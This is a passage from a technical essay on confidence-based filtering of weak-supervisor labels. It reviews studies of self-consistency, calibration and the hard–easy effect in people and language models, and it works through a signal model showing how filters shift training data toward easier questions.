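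*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that this can happen often. Fifty-three people on a graduate course asked OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models questions and collected 50 answers to each question. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The most common answer becomes the label, which is kept if at least 80% of the answers agree.

| Supervisor | All labels correct | Labels kept | Kept labels correct |
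|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

Filtering the largest model's labels would raise their purity by four points but discard nearly a quarter of them. On 28% of the questions, that model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, although usually only two or three participants asked each one. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since Ding found that a minority of questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

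Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer under every ordering for only 35% of the questions. A filter that reorders the options between samples, as Guo and Yang's does, would mark a question as uncertain if the answer changed with the order.

Requiring two supervisors to agree would help less than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. Ding also gave 48 of the questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 6 times out of 12 (50%), which is too few to rule out chance.

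Trick questions are an exception, because supervisors are often confident but wrong on them. A confidence filter therefore keeps most of these hard cases, but the student learns from wrong labels.

### Low confidence on easy cases

The opposite exception arises when a question has more than one right answer. If a supervisor writes "heart attack" in half its samples and "myocardial infarction" in the rest, a filter that compares the text will count them as an even split. Grouping answers by meaning solves that problem, but it does not help when the right answers differ in meaning.

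Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of twenty sampled answers, twelve are ibuprofen, six are acetaminophen (paracetamol) and two are wrong. The supervisor is right 90% of the time, but its most common answer makes up only 60% of the samples, so a filter that required 80% agreement would drop the case.

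To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers increased from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average self-consistency fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Confidence based on entropy also fell, even when the answers were grouped by meaning. Stated confidence, where the model gives a number for how sure it is, fell only slightly (from 94.8% to 92.3%) and was far too high throughout.

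The drop in self-consistency was 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 5.6 for the 8-billion one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate between them. They propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one.

When a task has many good answers, filtering by agreement can remove easy cases at a higher rate than hard ones. Most of the filtering experiments use questions with a single short answer, which do not reveal this problem. It could matter more for essays, advice or code.

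### How well confidence tracks correctness

Researchers usually evaluate a confidence score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence scores on Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to be a typical weak supervisor. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. Self-consistency here is the average similarity in meaning between five sampled answers.

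| Dataset | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.646 | 0.673 | – |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.548 | 0.838 | – |

On GSM8K, the model stated an average confidence of 98.8% and got 65.1% of the answers right. A filter based on stated confidence would have had almost no basis for separating right answers from wrong ones.

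To see how these figures affect purity and difficulty, we apply them to the 3,000 questions from the perfect-filter example. We assume that the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width at every level of difficulty, and that the filter keeps the top-scoring half. An AUROC of 0.84 then gives a purity of 76%, with hard questions making up 18% of the filtered set. An AUROC of 0.55 gives a purity of 54%, with hard questions at 31%. The weaker score has little effect on either the mix of difficulties or the share of errors.

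AUROC doesn't show whether a score detects errors or only difficulty. A score could depend on difficulty alone, with one value for every easy question, a lower one for every medium question and the lowest for every hard question. It would contain no information about which hard labels are right, but its AUROC on those 3,000 questions would be 0.90. Keeping the top half would give a purity of 80%, the same as the "good" filter in the table of three filters, but it would keep no correct labels on hard questions, while the "good" filter kept 40. A fairer test would calculate AUROC separately at each level of difficulty. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B cover whole datasets, so some of the separation probably comes from telling easy questions from hard ones.

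Results for stated confidence vary widely between models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which gave its maximum confidence on 97.7% of questions. The entropy of its output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and classifiers trained on its internal activations reached up to 0.837. The model's probabilities and activations seemed to contain information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

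By contrast, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 TriviaQA questions. Agreement with three extra samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. These results are based on just nine errors by one model and eight by the other, and three samples give a coarse score. In six of the seventeen errors, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer. When Meyer and colleagues asked for stated confidence again with equivalent prompts, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a filter using that threshold would keep or drop those answers depending on the prompt's wording.

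Model size probably explains part of the difference. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro for *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that larger models generally had more reliable confidence scores. The scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B were often close to random guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used both as supervisors, which may help explain why confidence was a poor filter in their experiments. Letting models reason before answering improved their confidence scores at every size Tao and colleagues compared.

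Greater ability does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103. A model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would score 0.09. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Poor calibration matters less for a filter that keeps the most confident half of the labels, because it uses only their order, but it can cause large errors in a filter with a fixed confidence threshold.

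The most reliable scores come from training on known answers. The network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues had an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 for each combination of subject and supervisor they tested. On chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples and 0.96 with 50,000. When they trained the network on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC fell to 0.556. An engineer who has no correct labels for the target task or a similar one must therefore rely on the supervisor's own confidence.

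## The hard–easy effect in people and language models

The signal model so far assumes that the supervisor knows how hard each question is. People and language models often misjudge this. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. Overconfidence is measured as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so someone who is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 points.

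Confidence falls as questions get harder, which is all the first premise requires. But accuracy falls faster, so a confidence filter keeps more hard cases than it would if the supervisor judged difficulty correctly.

### Experiments with people

Researchers usually study confidence with general-knowledge questions that have two possible answers. Participants choose one and state the probability that it is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results in which people were right about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

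In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were most overconfident on hard tests, less so on easier ones, and underconfident when they got more than about 80% of the answers right. However, they judged a question's difficulty by how many participants answered it correctly, and used the same answers to calculate overconfidence. This exaggerates the effect, because when participants happen to guess well on some questions, those questions look easier than they are and the participants look less overconfident.

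Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided the problem by setting the difficulty in advance. Their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Each question required comparing two numbers, which should be harder when the numbers are close. The researchers divided the larger number by the smaller one, then labelled the 250 questions with the highest ratios easy and the rest hard. Participants correctly answered 81.4% of the easy questions and 57.8% of the hard ones.

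The participants were 12 untrained people, 15 people who had earlier received feedback on their calibration over 3 or 11 sessions, and 8 experts who studied probability judgements, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. For each person, the researchers divided the fall in average confidence from the easy to the hard questions by the fall in accuracy. A ratio of 1 means confidence fell as much as accuracy, and a ratio of 0 means confidence did not change. The table gives this ratio as the fall in confidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy.

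| Group | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Fall in confidence per 10-point fall in accuracy | "Certain" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 3.7 points | 85% |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 3.0 points | 96% |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 6.0 points | 97% |

Every participant was less confident on the hard questions, but nobody's confidence fell as much as their accuracy. The trained group had the best calibration overall but was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group. A supervisor who is well calibrated on average may therefore still be overconfident or underconfident at a given level of difficulty.

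The experts were more sensitive to difficulty than the other two groups, but they overcorrected and were underconfident. On easy questions where they reported 50% confidence, they were right 59% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that insensitivity to difficulty would be hard to overcome, because people judge difficulty mainly by how unsure they feel. To correct for it, people might have to decide how sure they are first, then lower that figure if the question looks hard. Neither researcher had consciously done this. The results for the experts are suggestive at best, because there were only eight of them and two had designed the study.

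Subject expertise may not solve the problem either. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right, but when they were wrong they were at least as confident as the non-experts. A confidence filter could therefore let through an expert's mistakes as easily as a novice's, though experts would probably make fewer.

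### Explanations for the effect

Some psychologists attribute overconfidence to biased thinking. Koriat and colleagues, for example, proposed that people search their memory for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. If this were the main cause, people should be overconfident on most kinds of question, including fairly easy ones. This bias does not readily explain why people are underconfident on the easiest questions.

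Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, instead blame the choice of questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues they learned from experience. Suppose a German has to say which of two cities is larger, and only one has a football team in the top national league. In West Germany in the 1988/89 season, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who chose that city with 91% confidence would be well calibrated if the pairs were chosen at random.

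But people who write quizzes prefer surprising questions. A typical one asks whether New York or Rome is farther north, and almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Many such questions in a test lower accuracy without lowering confidence, because people rely on the same cues they use for ordinary questions. Tests that people find hard would then tend to have many misleading questions. On this theory, the hard–easy effect should disappear if the hard and easy tests are both random samples of the questions people meet in ordinary life. It should even reverse if a random sample is harder than a test designed to be tricky.

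Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 80 students 50 ordinary quiz questions and 300 questions comparing the populations of two West German cities. The city questions covered every pair among 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the quiz questions, the students were 66.7% confident on average, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. When they said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the quiz questions and 90.8% of the time on the city questions. This fits the theory, but the city questions were also easier, so the hard–easy effect itself could explain the difference.

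Erev, Wallsten and Budescu proposed a different explanation in 1994, that stated confidence is noisy. Suppose someone always knows their exact chance of being right but reports a number that is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. Reports can't go below 50% or above 100%. When the person is guessing, they report either 60% or 50%, which averages 55%. When they are certain, they report either 100% or 90%, which averages 95%. They therefore appear overconfident by 5 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 5 on the easiest.

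Noise has a similar effect away from the ends of the scale. Confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated, so when a researcher selects questions with very low accuracy, average confidence on them will usually be less extreme. This regression to the mean also occurs when the researcher selects answers with very high confidence, whose accuracy will usually be less extreme. The same answers can therefore show underconfidence on easy questions when grouped by difficulty, and overconfidence among high-confidence answers when grouped by confidence.

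### What remains after correction

In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tested these explanations against results from many studies of two-option general-knowledge questions. They compared 95 groups of participants who answered selected questions with 35 groups who answered randomly sampled ones.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
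|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Random samples | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Confidence was the same on selected and randomly sampled questions, as Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts, and overconfidence almost disappeared on the random samples. Juslin and colleagues also compared hard tests of each kind on which people got 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random samples. The choice of questions therefore affected overconfidence even when the tests were equally difficult, but it did not account for all of it.

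The random samples still showed a hard–easy effect. A line fitted to those results predicts overconfidence of about 12 points on a test where people get half the answers right, and underconfidence of about 14 points on one where they get every answer right. Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove two statistical distortions from 17 sets of results collected in their own laboratory.

The researchers estimated how much noise people added when reporting their confidence, and subtracted the effect it would have at the ends of the scale. They also avoided the flaw in the 1977 study by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. When the same questions are used for both, chance alone can produce a hard–easy effect. Suppose people are 75% confident on each of four topics and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If people happen to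 score 80% on two topics and 70% on the others, they look underconfident by 5 points on the "easy" topics and overconfident by 5 on the "hard" ones.

The next table shows their results in the same measure as before, the fall in confidence for each 10-point fall in accuracy. Without a hard–easy effect, confidence would also fall by 10 points.

| Correction | Fall in confidence per 10-point fall in accuracy |
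|---|---|
| None | 3.7 points |
| Noise at the ends of the scale | 5.9 points |
| Separate questions for difficulty and overconfidence | 5.8 points |
| Both | 8.0 points |

After both corrections, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 10.7 points, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. Juslin and colleagues themselves warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined.

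Using the same answers to measure difficulty and overconfidence distorts a researcher's results but doesn't affect which labels a filter keeps. Noise in the reported confidence does affect this, because the filter uses the reported number. The most relevant figure for a filter is therefore 5.8 points, which corrects only for the first distortion. The 1980 experiment also avoided that distortion, and its result for untrained people was 3.7 points on questions taken from almanacs. Both figures suggest that the effect is large enough to matter to a filter, even if people have no deep-seated bias towards overconfidence.

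The causes also need different remedies. Averaging several confidence reports would reduce noise, while prompting the supervisor to consider why it might be wrong could reduce bias. Neither would help much with misleading questions, because the supervisor would keep relying on the same cue.

### The effect in language models

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan mostly fixed in advance. Across all sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%.

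The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On science questions and SAT reading questions, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. But these sets differ in more than difficulty, so something else about logic puzzles might produce the overconfidence.

Michael and colleagues therefore wrote a set called LifeEval, in which the task stays the same while the difficulty changes. A question might describe a man who has lived to at least 80. The model guesses the age at which he will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the model's confidence. They defined difficulty as

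$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \text{probability of success for the best possible guess}$$

If the best possible guess on a question has a 20% chance of being right, the question's difficulty is 0.8. This measure does not depend on the models' answers, so it avoids the flaw in the 1977 study.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the easier task to the harder one, confidence fell by 46.3 points and accuracy by 82.4, so confidence fell by 5.6 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. This rate is between those of the untrained people and the experts in the 1980 experiment, though the tasks and confidence scales are too different for a close comparison. Some of the gap on the hardest questions could be due to noise,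 because 9.6% is near the bottom of the scale and confidence can be too high by more than it can be too low.

The models differed greatly, which the average does not show. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were chat models. The table's "increase in overconfidence" is for each 10-point increase in difficulty.

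| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Increase in overconfidence | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups were nearly optimal. They differed mainly in how well they judged their chances. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case. Its overconfidence rose by almost 10 points for each 10-point increase in difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed. For DeepSeek-R1, the increase was only 0.5 points.

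The reasoning models' advantage might come from their training, but most of them were newer or larger than the chat models. The two groups' results also overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, showed a smaller effect (1.9 points) than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4 (3.3 points). The researchers prompted every model to reason step by step, so telling a chat model to write out its reasoning did not eliminate the difference.

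LifeEval questions are hard for a different reason from the cases in the argument about filtering. Nobody can predict the exact year of a stranger's death, so a more capable supervisor could do little better. The difficulty is also obvious from the question, which includes how close the guess has to be. A supervisor checking a long proof gets no such hint and might misjudge its difficulty by more. But a model could be bad at estimating probabilities of death and still be good at noticing when a proof is beyond it.

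*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect more directly, using exam questions. Three models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level and stated their confidence in each answer. The table shows an easy subject and a hard one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

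| Model | High-school biology: accuracy | Calibration error | Expert chemistry: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 30.6% | 50.7 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.7% | 2.3 points | 32.2% | 51.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 2.9 points | 35.0% | 48.5 points |

If all of the error in expert chemistry was overconfidence, the models' average confidence was between 81% and 84%, while about two thirds of their answers were wrong. A drop in confidence from about 90% to just over 80% would only barely satisfy the first premise. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than people in an earlier study, although those people had answered different questions.

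They also asked the models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, without answering them at the same time. This reduced the calibration error in expert chemistry to between 16 and 22 points. But in college biology it raised the error from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama-3-70B and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3 Sonnet. For these two models, the method seems to have lowered confidence on easy and hard questions alike. GPT-4o, however, became more sensitive to difficulty.

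Students tested by Gigerenzer and colleagues had shown a similar difference between judging single answers and judging a whole set. They were overconfident about individual quiz answers, but their estimates of how many of the 50 they had got right were off by only about one on average. From this kind of estimate, an engineer could tell that a batch of labels is poor, but not which labels to remove.

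### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in Michael and colleagues' study date from 2025. The results for reasoning models suggest that the effect may be smaller in current systems, but an experiment from August 2026 gives reason for caution. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in two versions, one of which included an extra passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

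The passage reduced the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 points, and models with reasoning ability lost as much accuracy as those without. Yet the models rated problems as easier on average when the passage was included. The passage also reduced accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy. These ratings suggest that a supervisor can sometimes judge a problem to be easier when it has become harder, although a difficulty rating is not the same as confidence in an answer.

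The models also gave nearly the same answers each time they were asked. Akimitsu ran each version through each model five times and scored how stable the final answer was, with 1 meaning no changes. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the misleading passage lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but stability only from 0.878 to 0.869. A filter based on repeated answers would have been unlikely to detect the lost accuracy from this score. However, the models ran at temperature zero, which suppresses random variation. The self-consistency filters in earlier experiments sample varied answers, so they might have detected more of the mistakes.

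Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which makes it harder to filter labels by confidence. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence reports were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. If many labels have exactly 90% confidence, the filter has to keep or drop all of them.

Using the model's output probabilities instead avoids most of the rounding, but Michael and colleagues found that these probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, it will almost certainly give C as its final answer, so the probability of that final C mostly measures whether the model will repeat itself.

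### A supervisor that cannot judge difficulty

The signal model shows what happens to a filter when the supervisor cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. As before, the supervisor chooses between two answers using a noisy signal $x$, and a smaller $d$ means a harder question. But now it treats every question as though $d$ were 1. Its confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|}}$$

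and a threshold of 0.9 keeps any label with $|x|$ of at least 1.099, however hard the question really is. The share of labels kept at each level is

$$r(d) = \Phi(d - 1.099) + \Phi(-d - 1.099)$$

The first term again counts correct labels and the second counts wrong ones.

| $d$ | Labels correct before filtering | Average confidence | Labels kept | Kept labels that are correct | Labels kept if the supervisor knows $d$ |
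|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 94.0% | 81.7% | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 47.9% | 96.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 83.3% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 27.2% | 50.0% | 0% |

The supervisor is underconfident on the easiest questions and overconfident on those harder than $d = 1$. Its confidence still falls with difficulty, because hard questions produce weaker signals, so the filter still removes hard cases at a higher rate than easy ones. But the filter keeps a third of the labels at $d = 0.5$, almost seven times as many as it would if the supervisor knew the difficulty, and more than a quarter of the labels at $d = 0$, where the supervisor is only guessing.

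This supervisor makes a mistake by assuming that all questions are equally hard, but the effect does not depend on that mistake. Suppose half the questions have $d = 2$ and half have $d = 0.5$. The supervisor knows these proportions but can't tell which kind of question it has. It can allow for both possibilities when it calculates the odds in favour of answer A:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2} + e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+2)^2/2} + e^{-(x+0.5)^2/2}}$$

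These odds are exactly right given what the supervisor knows. Over the whole set, its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But on the easy questions it is 91.7% confident on average and right 97.7% of the time, which makes it underconfident by 6 points. On the hard questions it is 75.2% confident on average and right 69.1% of the time, which makes it overconfident by about 6 points. The two errors cancel out over the whole set.

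With a threshold of 0.9, the filter keeps 73% of the easy labels and 21% of the hard ones. About 97% of all the labels it keeps are correct, but only 87% of the hard ones are. An engineer who checked calibration over the whole set would find nothing wrong, even though the hard labels are less reliable than the threshold implies.

Juslin and colleagues found something similar in people. When they grouped the random-sample tests by average confidence instead of difficulty, overconfidence was close to zero whether confidence was low or high. In real data, therefore, calibration can be good at each level of confidence but poor at each level of difficulty.

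### Where the wrong labels end up

The table shows the effect on a training set with 1,000 questions at each of three levels, $d = 2$, $d = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, where those at $d = 0.5$ count as hard. It compares a supervisor that uses the true difficulty of each question with one that assumes $d = 1$ throughout. Both use a threshold of 0.9.

| | Knows difficulty | Assumes $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels kept | 1,459 | 1,626 |
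| Purity | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Hard labels kept | 48 | 330 |
| Correct hard labels kept | 45 | 275 |
| Hard questions as a share of kept labels | 3% | 20% |
| Hard questions as a share of wrong labels | 13% | 74% |

The supervisor that can't judge difficulty produces a larger training set with far more hard questions, and purity falls by less than three points. But about three quarters of the wrong labels are now on hard questions. A student trained on this set would get wrong labels on one in six hard questions, and correct labels on nearly all of the easiest ones.

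The hard–easy effect therefore weakens the second premise, because the filter removes fewer hard cases. It also changes the possible harm to the student. If the supervisor's confidence falls on hard cases, the student sees few of them and may learn too little about them. An overconfident supervisor lets more hard cases through the filter, but the student may then learn the supervisor's mistakes on them. When most of the kept labels are easy, overall purity can be high even if many of the hard labels are wrong.

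### Correcting for difficulty

An engineer can remove the effect by recalibrating confidence separately at each level of difficulty. The engineer uses cases with known answers at each level to measure how often the supervisor is right when it states a given confidence, then replaces the stated confidence with that success rate. For example, if a supervisor is right on only 75% of the hard questions it answers with 90% confidence, the confidence for those labels becomes 75%, and a filter with a 90% threshold drops them.

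Recalibrating all the questions together, by contrast, would still give easy and hard questions with the same stated confidence the same new figure. If every 90% became 80%, for example, the number of labels that pass a fixed threshold might change, but a filter that keeps the most confident half would generally keep the same labels.

In the signal model, correcting for difficulty amounts to choosing a different confidence threshold for each difficulty level. The supervisor that assumes $d = 1$ keeps any label with a signal of at least 1.099. A signal of that strength justifies 98.8% confidence at $d = 2$, 90% at $d = 1$, 75% at $d = 0.5$, and only 50% at $d = 0$. The uncorrected filter therefore keeps the same labels as a corrected one with these four confidence thresholds, so its standard is unintentionally lower for harder questions.

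Whether lower standards help the student depends on what it learns from the extra labels. In the example with 3,000 questions, the uncorrected filter keeps about 282 more hard labels, about 230 correct and 52 wrong. If all correct labels help equally and all wrong ones harm equally, the extra labels help overall unless a wrong label does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The uncorrected filter also loses about 115 labels at the easiest level, but the student probably needs those least.

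The errors in the signal model are random, which favours keeping the extra labels. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models coped much better with random errors than with patterned ones. If the 52 wrong labels came from a single misunderstanding, such as always ignoring an exception to a rule, the student could learn it.

Correction also looks better when the supervisor can only guess on many of the hard cases. At $d = 0$, the uncorrected filter keeps about 272 of 1,000 labels, all no better than guesses. At $d = 0.5$, it adds labels that are right more than 80% of the time. These labels might well help a student with little existing ability on such cases, but their errors could do more harm to a student that already answers 95% of the cases correctly.

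Trick questions, on which the supervisor is confident but nearly always wrong, are the strongest reason to recalibrate. If the engineer can identify a group of these questions and knows the answers to some, recalibration lowers the supervisor's confidence on the whole group to nearly zero, and the filter removes them. But if the trick questions are mixed in with easy questions that look the same, recalibration barely lowers the supervisor's confidence on them, because the supervisor is right on most of the mixed group.

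The engineer therefore needs a measure of difficulty that works on cases without known answers. In LifeEval, the margin of error given in each question provides one, but most training data has no equivalent. Human ratings are often a poor substitute, and ranking cases by other models' errors requires known answers.

An engineer with a usable measure can choose the thresholds instead of letting the supervisor's misjudgements determine them. A threshold of 75% on hard questions and 90% on the others would keep more hard cases, but also more errors.

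## How filtering changes the difficulty of training data

The signal model predicts that a confidence filter will remove hard cases at a higher rate than easy ones, but the model's numbers are invented. The best measurements come from mathematics and chess, where questions have known answers and difficulty ratings that do not depend on the supervisor. In these datasets, filters removed far more of the hard questions than of the easy ones, even when the filter could check every label against the correct answer.

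### Agreement filtering on competition mathematics

Shi and colleagues measured the shift on about 6,000 training questions from the MATH dataset, which people have rated for difficulty from 1 to 5, with 5 the hardest. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered each question ten times, and the researchers raised the self-consistency threshold until all ten answers had to agree. The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66.

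The average difficulty does not show how many questions survive at each level, but a rough calculation can indicate the scale of the loss. Suppose levels 1 to 5 originally made up 10%, 15%, 20%, 27% and 28% of the questions, for an average of 3.48. If the filter kept questions at each level at 64% of the rate for the level below, the average would drop to about 2.66. Level 5 questions would then survive at about a sixth of the rate of Level 1 questions, and their share of the set would fall from 28% to 12%.

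Filtering also changed the mix of topics. Questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% of the set to 4.31%. The ratio of these shares shows that the filter kept such questions at about 40% of the average rate. Shi and colleagues found that the smaller topics tended to shrink most.

If the supervisor has low confidence on probability questions but high confidence on algebra, algebra might fill almost all of a quota for Level 5 questions. The student would then train on plenty of hard questions but few on probability, where the supervisor was weakest. An engineer who checks only the difficulty levels could miss this gap.

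### Filters trained to spot errors

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared their trained network, which predicts whether a label is correct, with simpler ways of choosing labels. They used puzzles from the chess website Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how well human players do on it. The supervisor was Qwen3-0.6B, trained briefly on 10,000 other puzzles so that it could produce valid moves. Each method chose 50,000 puzzles.

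Randomly selected puzzles had ratings close to those of the whole pool. The puzzles selected by the network had a lower average and median rating than those selected at random or by the supervisor's confidence. About 95% of the labels the network selected were correct, although the supervisor solved only 6.9% of test puzzles. With a supervisor this weak, most of the correct labels are probably on easy puzzles, so a filter that selects correct labels will also select easy puzzles.

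Their Omni-MATH results include the number of problems the network selected in each difficulty band, so we can calculate coverage. The table compares three supervisors from the same model family.

| Difficulty rating | Problems in pool | Kept, Qwen3-1.7B | Kept, Qwen3-4B | Kept, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 71% | 67% | 78% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 9% | 18% | 20% |
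| 4 to 5 | 957 | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| All | 2,749 | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Problems rated 4 or higher for difficulty made up 67% of the pool, but only 12% of the set selected from the smallest supervisor's labels, 29% for the middle one and 20% for the largest. With the smallest supervisor, problems in the easiest band were about 45 times as likely to be kept as those in the hardest. The shift toward easier problems was smallest with the middle supervisor.

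Part of the shift comes from how many labels the researchers decided to keep. They based the size of each set on the number of problems the supervisor had solved, so a weak supervisor produced a small set. A larger set would have included more hard problems.

Many of the labels selected in these three sets were wrong, especially on hard problems. Removing every wrong label further reduces the share of problems rated 4 or higher, from 12% to about 3%, from 29% to 19% and from 20% to 12%. This suggests that better error detection would increase the shift toward easier problems, as in the perfect-filter example. However, a better filter would also find some correct hard labels that this one missed, partly offsetting the increase.

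When Uzunoğlu and colleagues limited errors to 10% in their chess experiment, the filter kept only 16.1% of the pool. Much of this loss was unavoidable. If a supervisor solves a share $a$ of the puzzles, a filter that allows 10% errors can keep at most

$$\frac{a}{0.9}$$

of the pool, because at least nine tenths of what it keeps must be correct. The two chess supervisors solved 28.5% and 6.9% of test puzzles, so their limits would be about 32% and 8% if the pool resembled the test. The 16.1% result must then have come from the stronger supervisor, and the filter kept about half of what a perfect one could have. The figure covers the whole pool, so the coverage of hard puzzles could have been much lower.

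### Filtering with the correct answers

A filter can change the mix of difficulties without using confidence. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets made by rejection sampling, in which a model writes several solutions to each question and a filter keeps only those with the right final answer. One was the part of MetaMathQA in which GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to the MATH training questions.

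The table shows the share of questions at each level for which at least one solution survived. The second row is ordinary rejection sampling with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics, and the third is the researchers' method with the same model.

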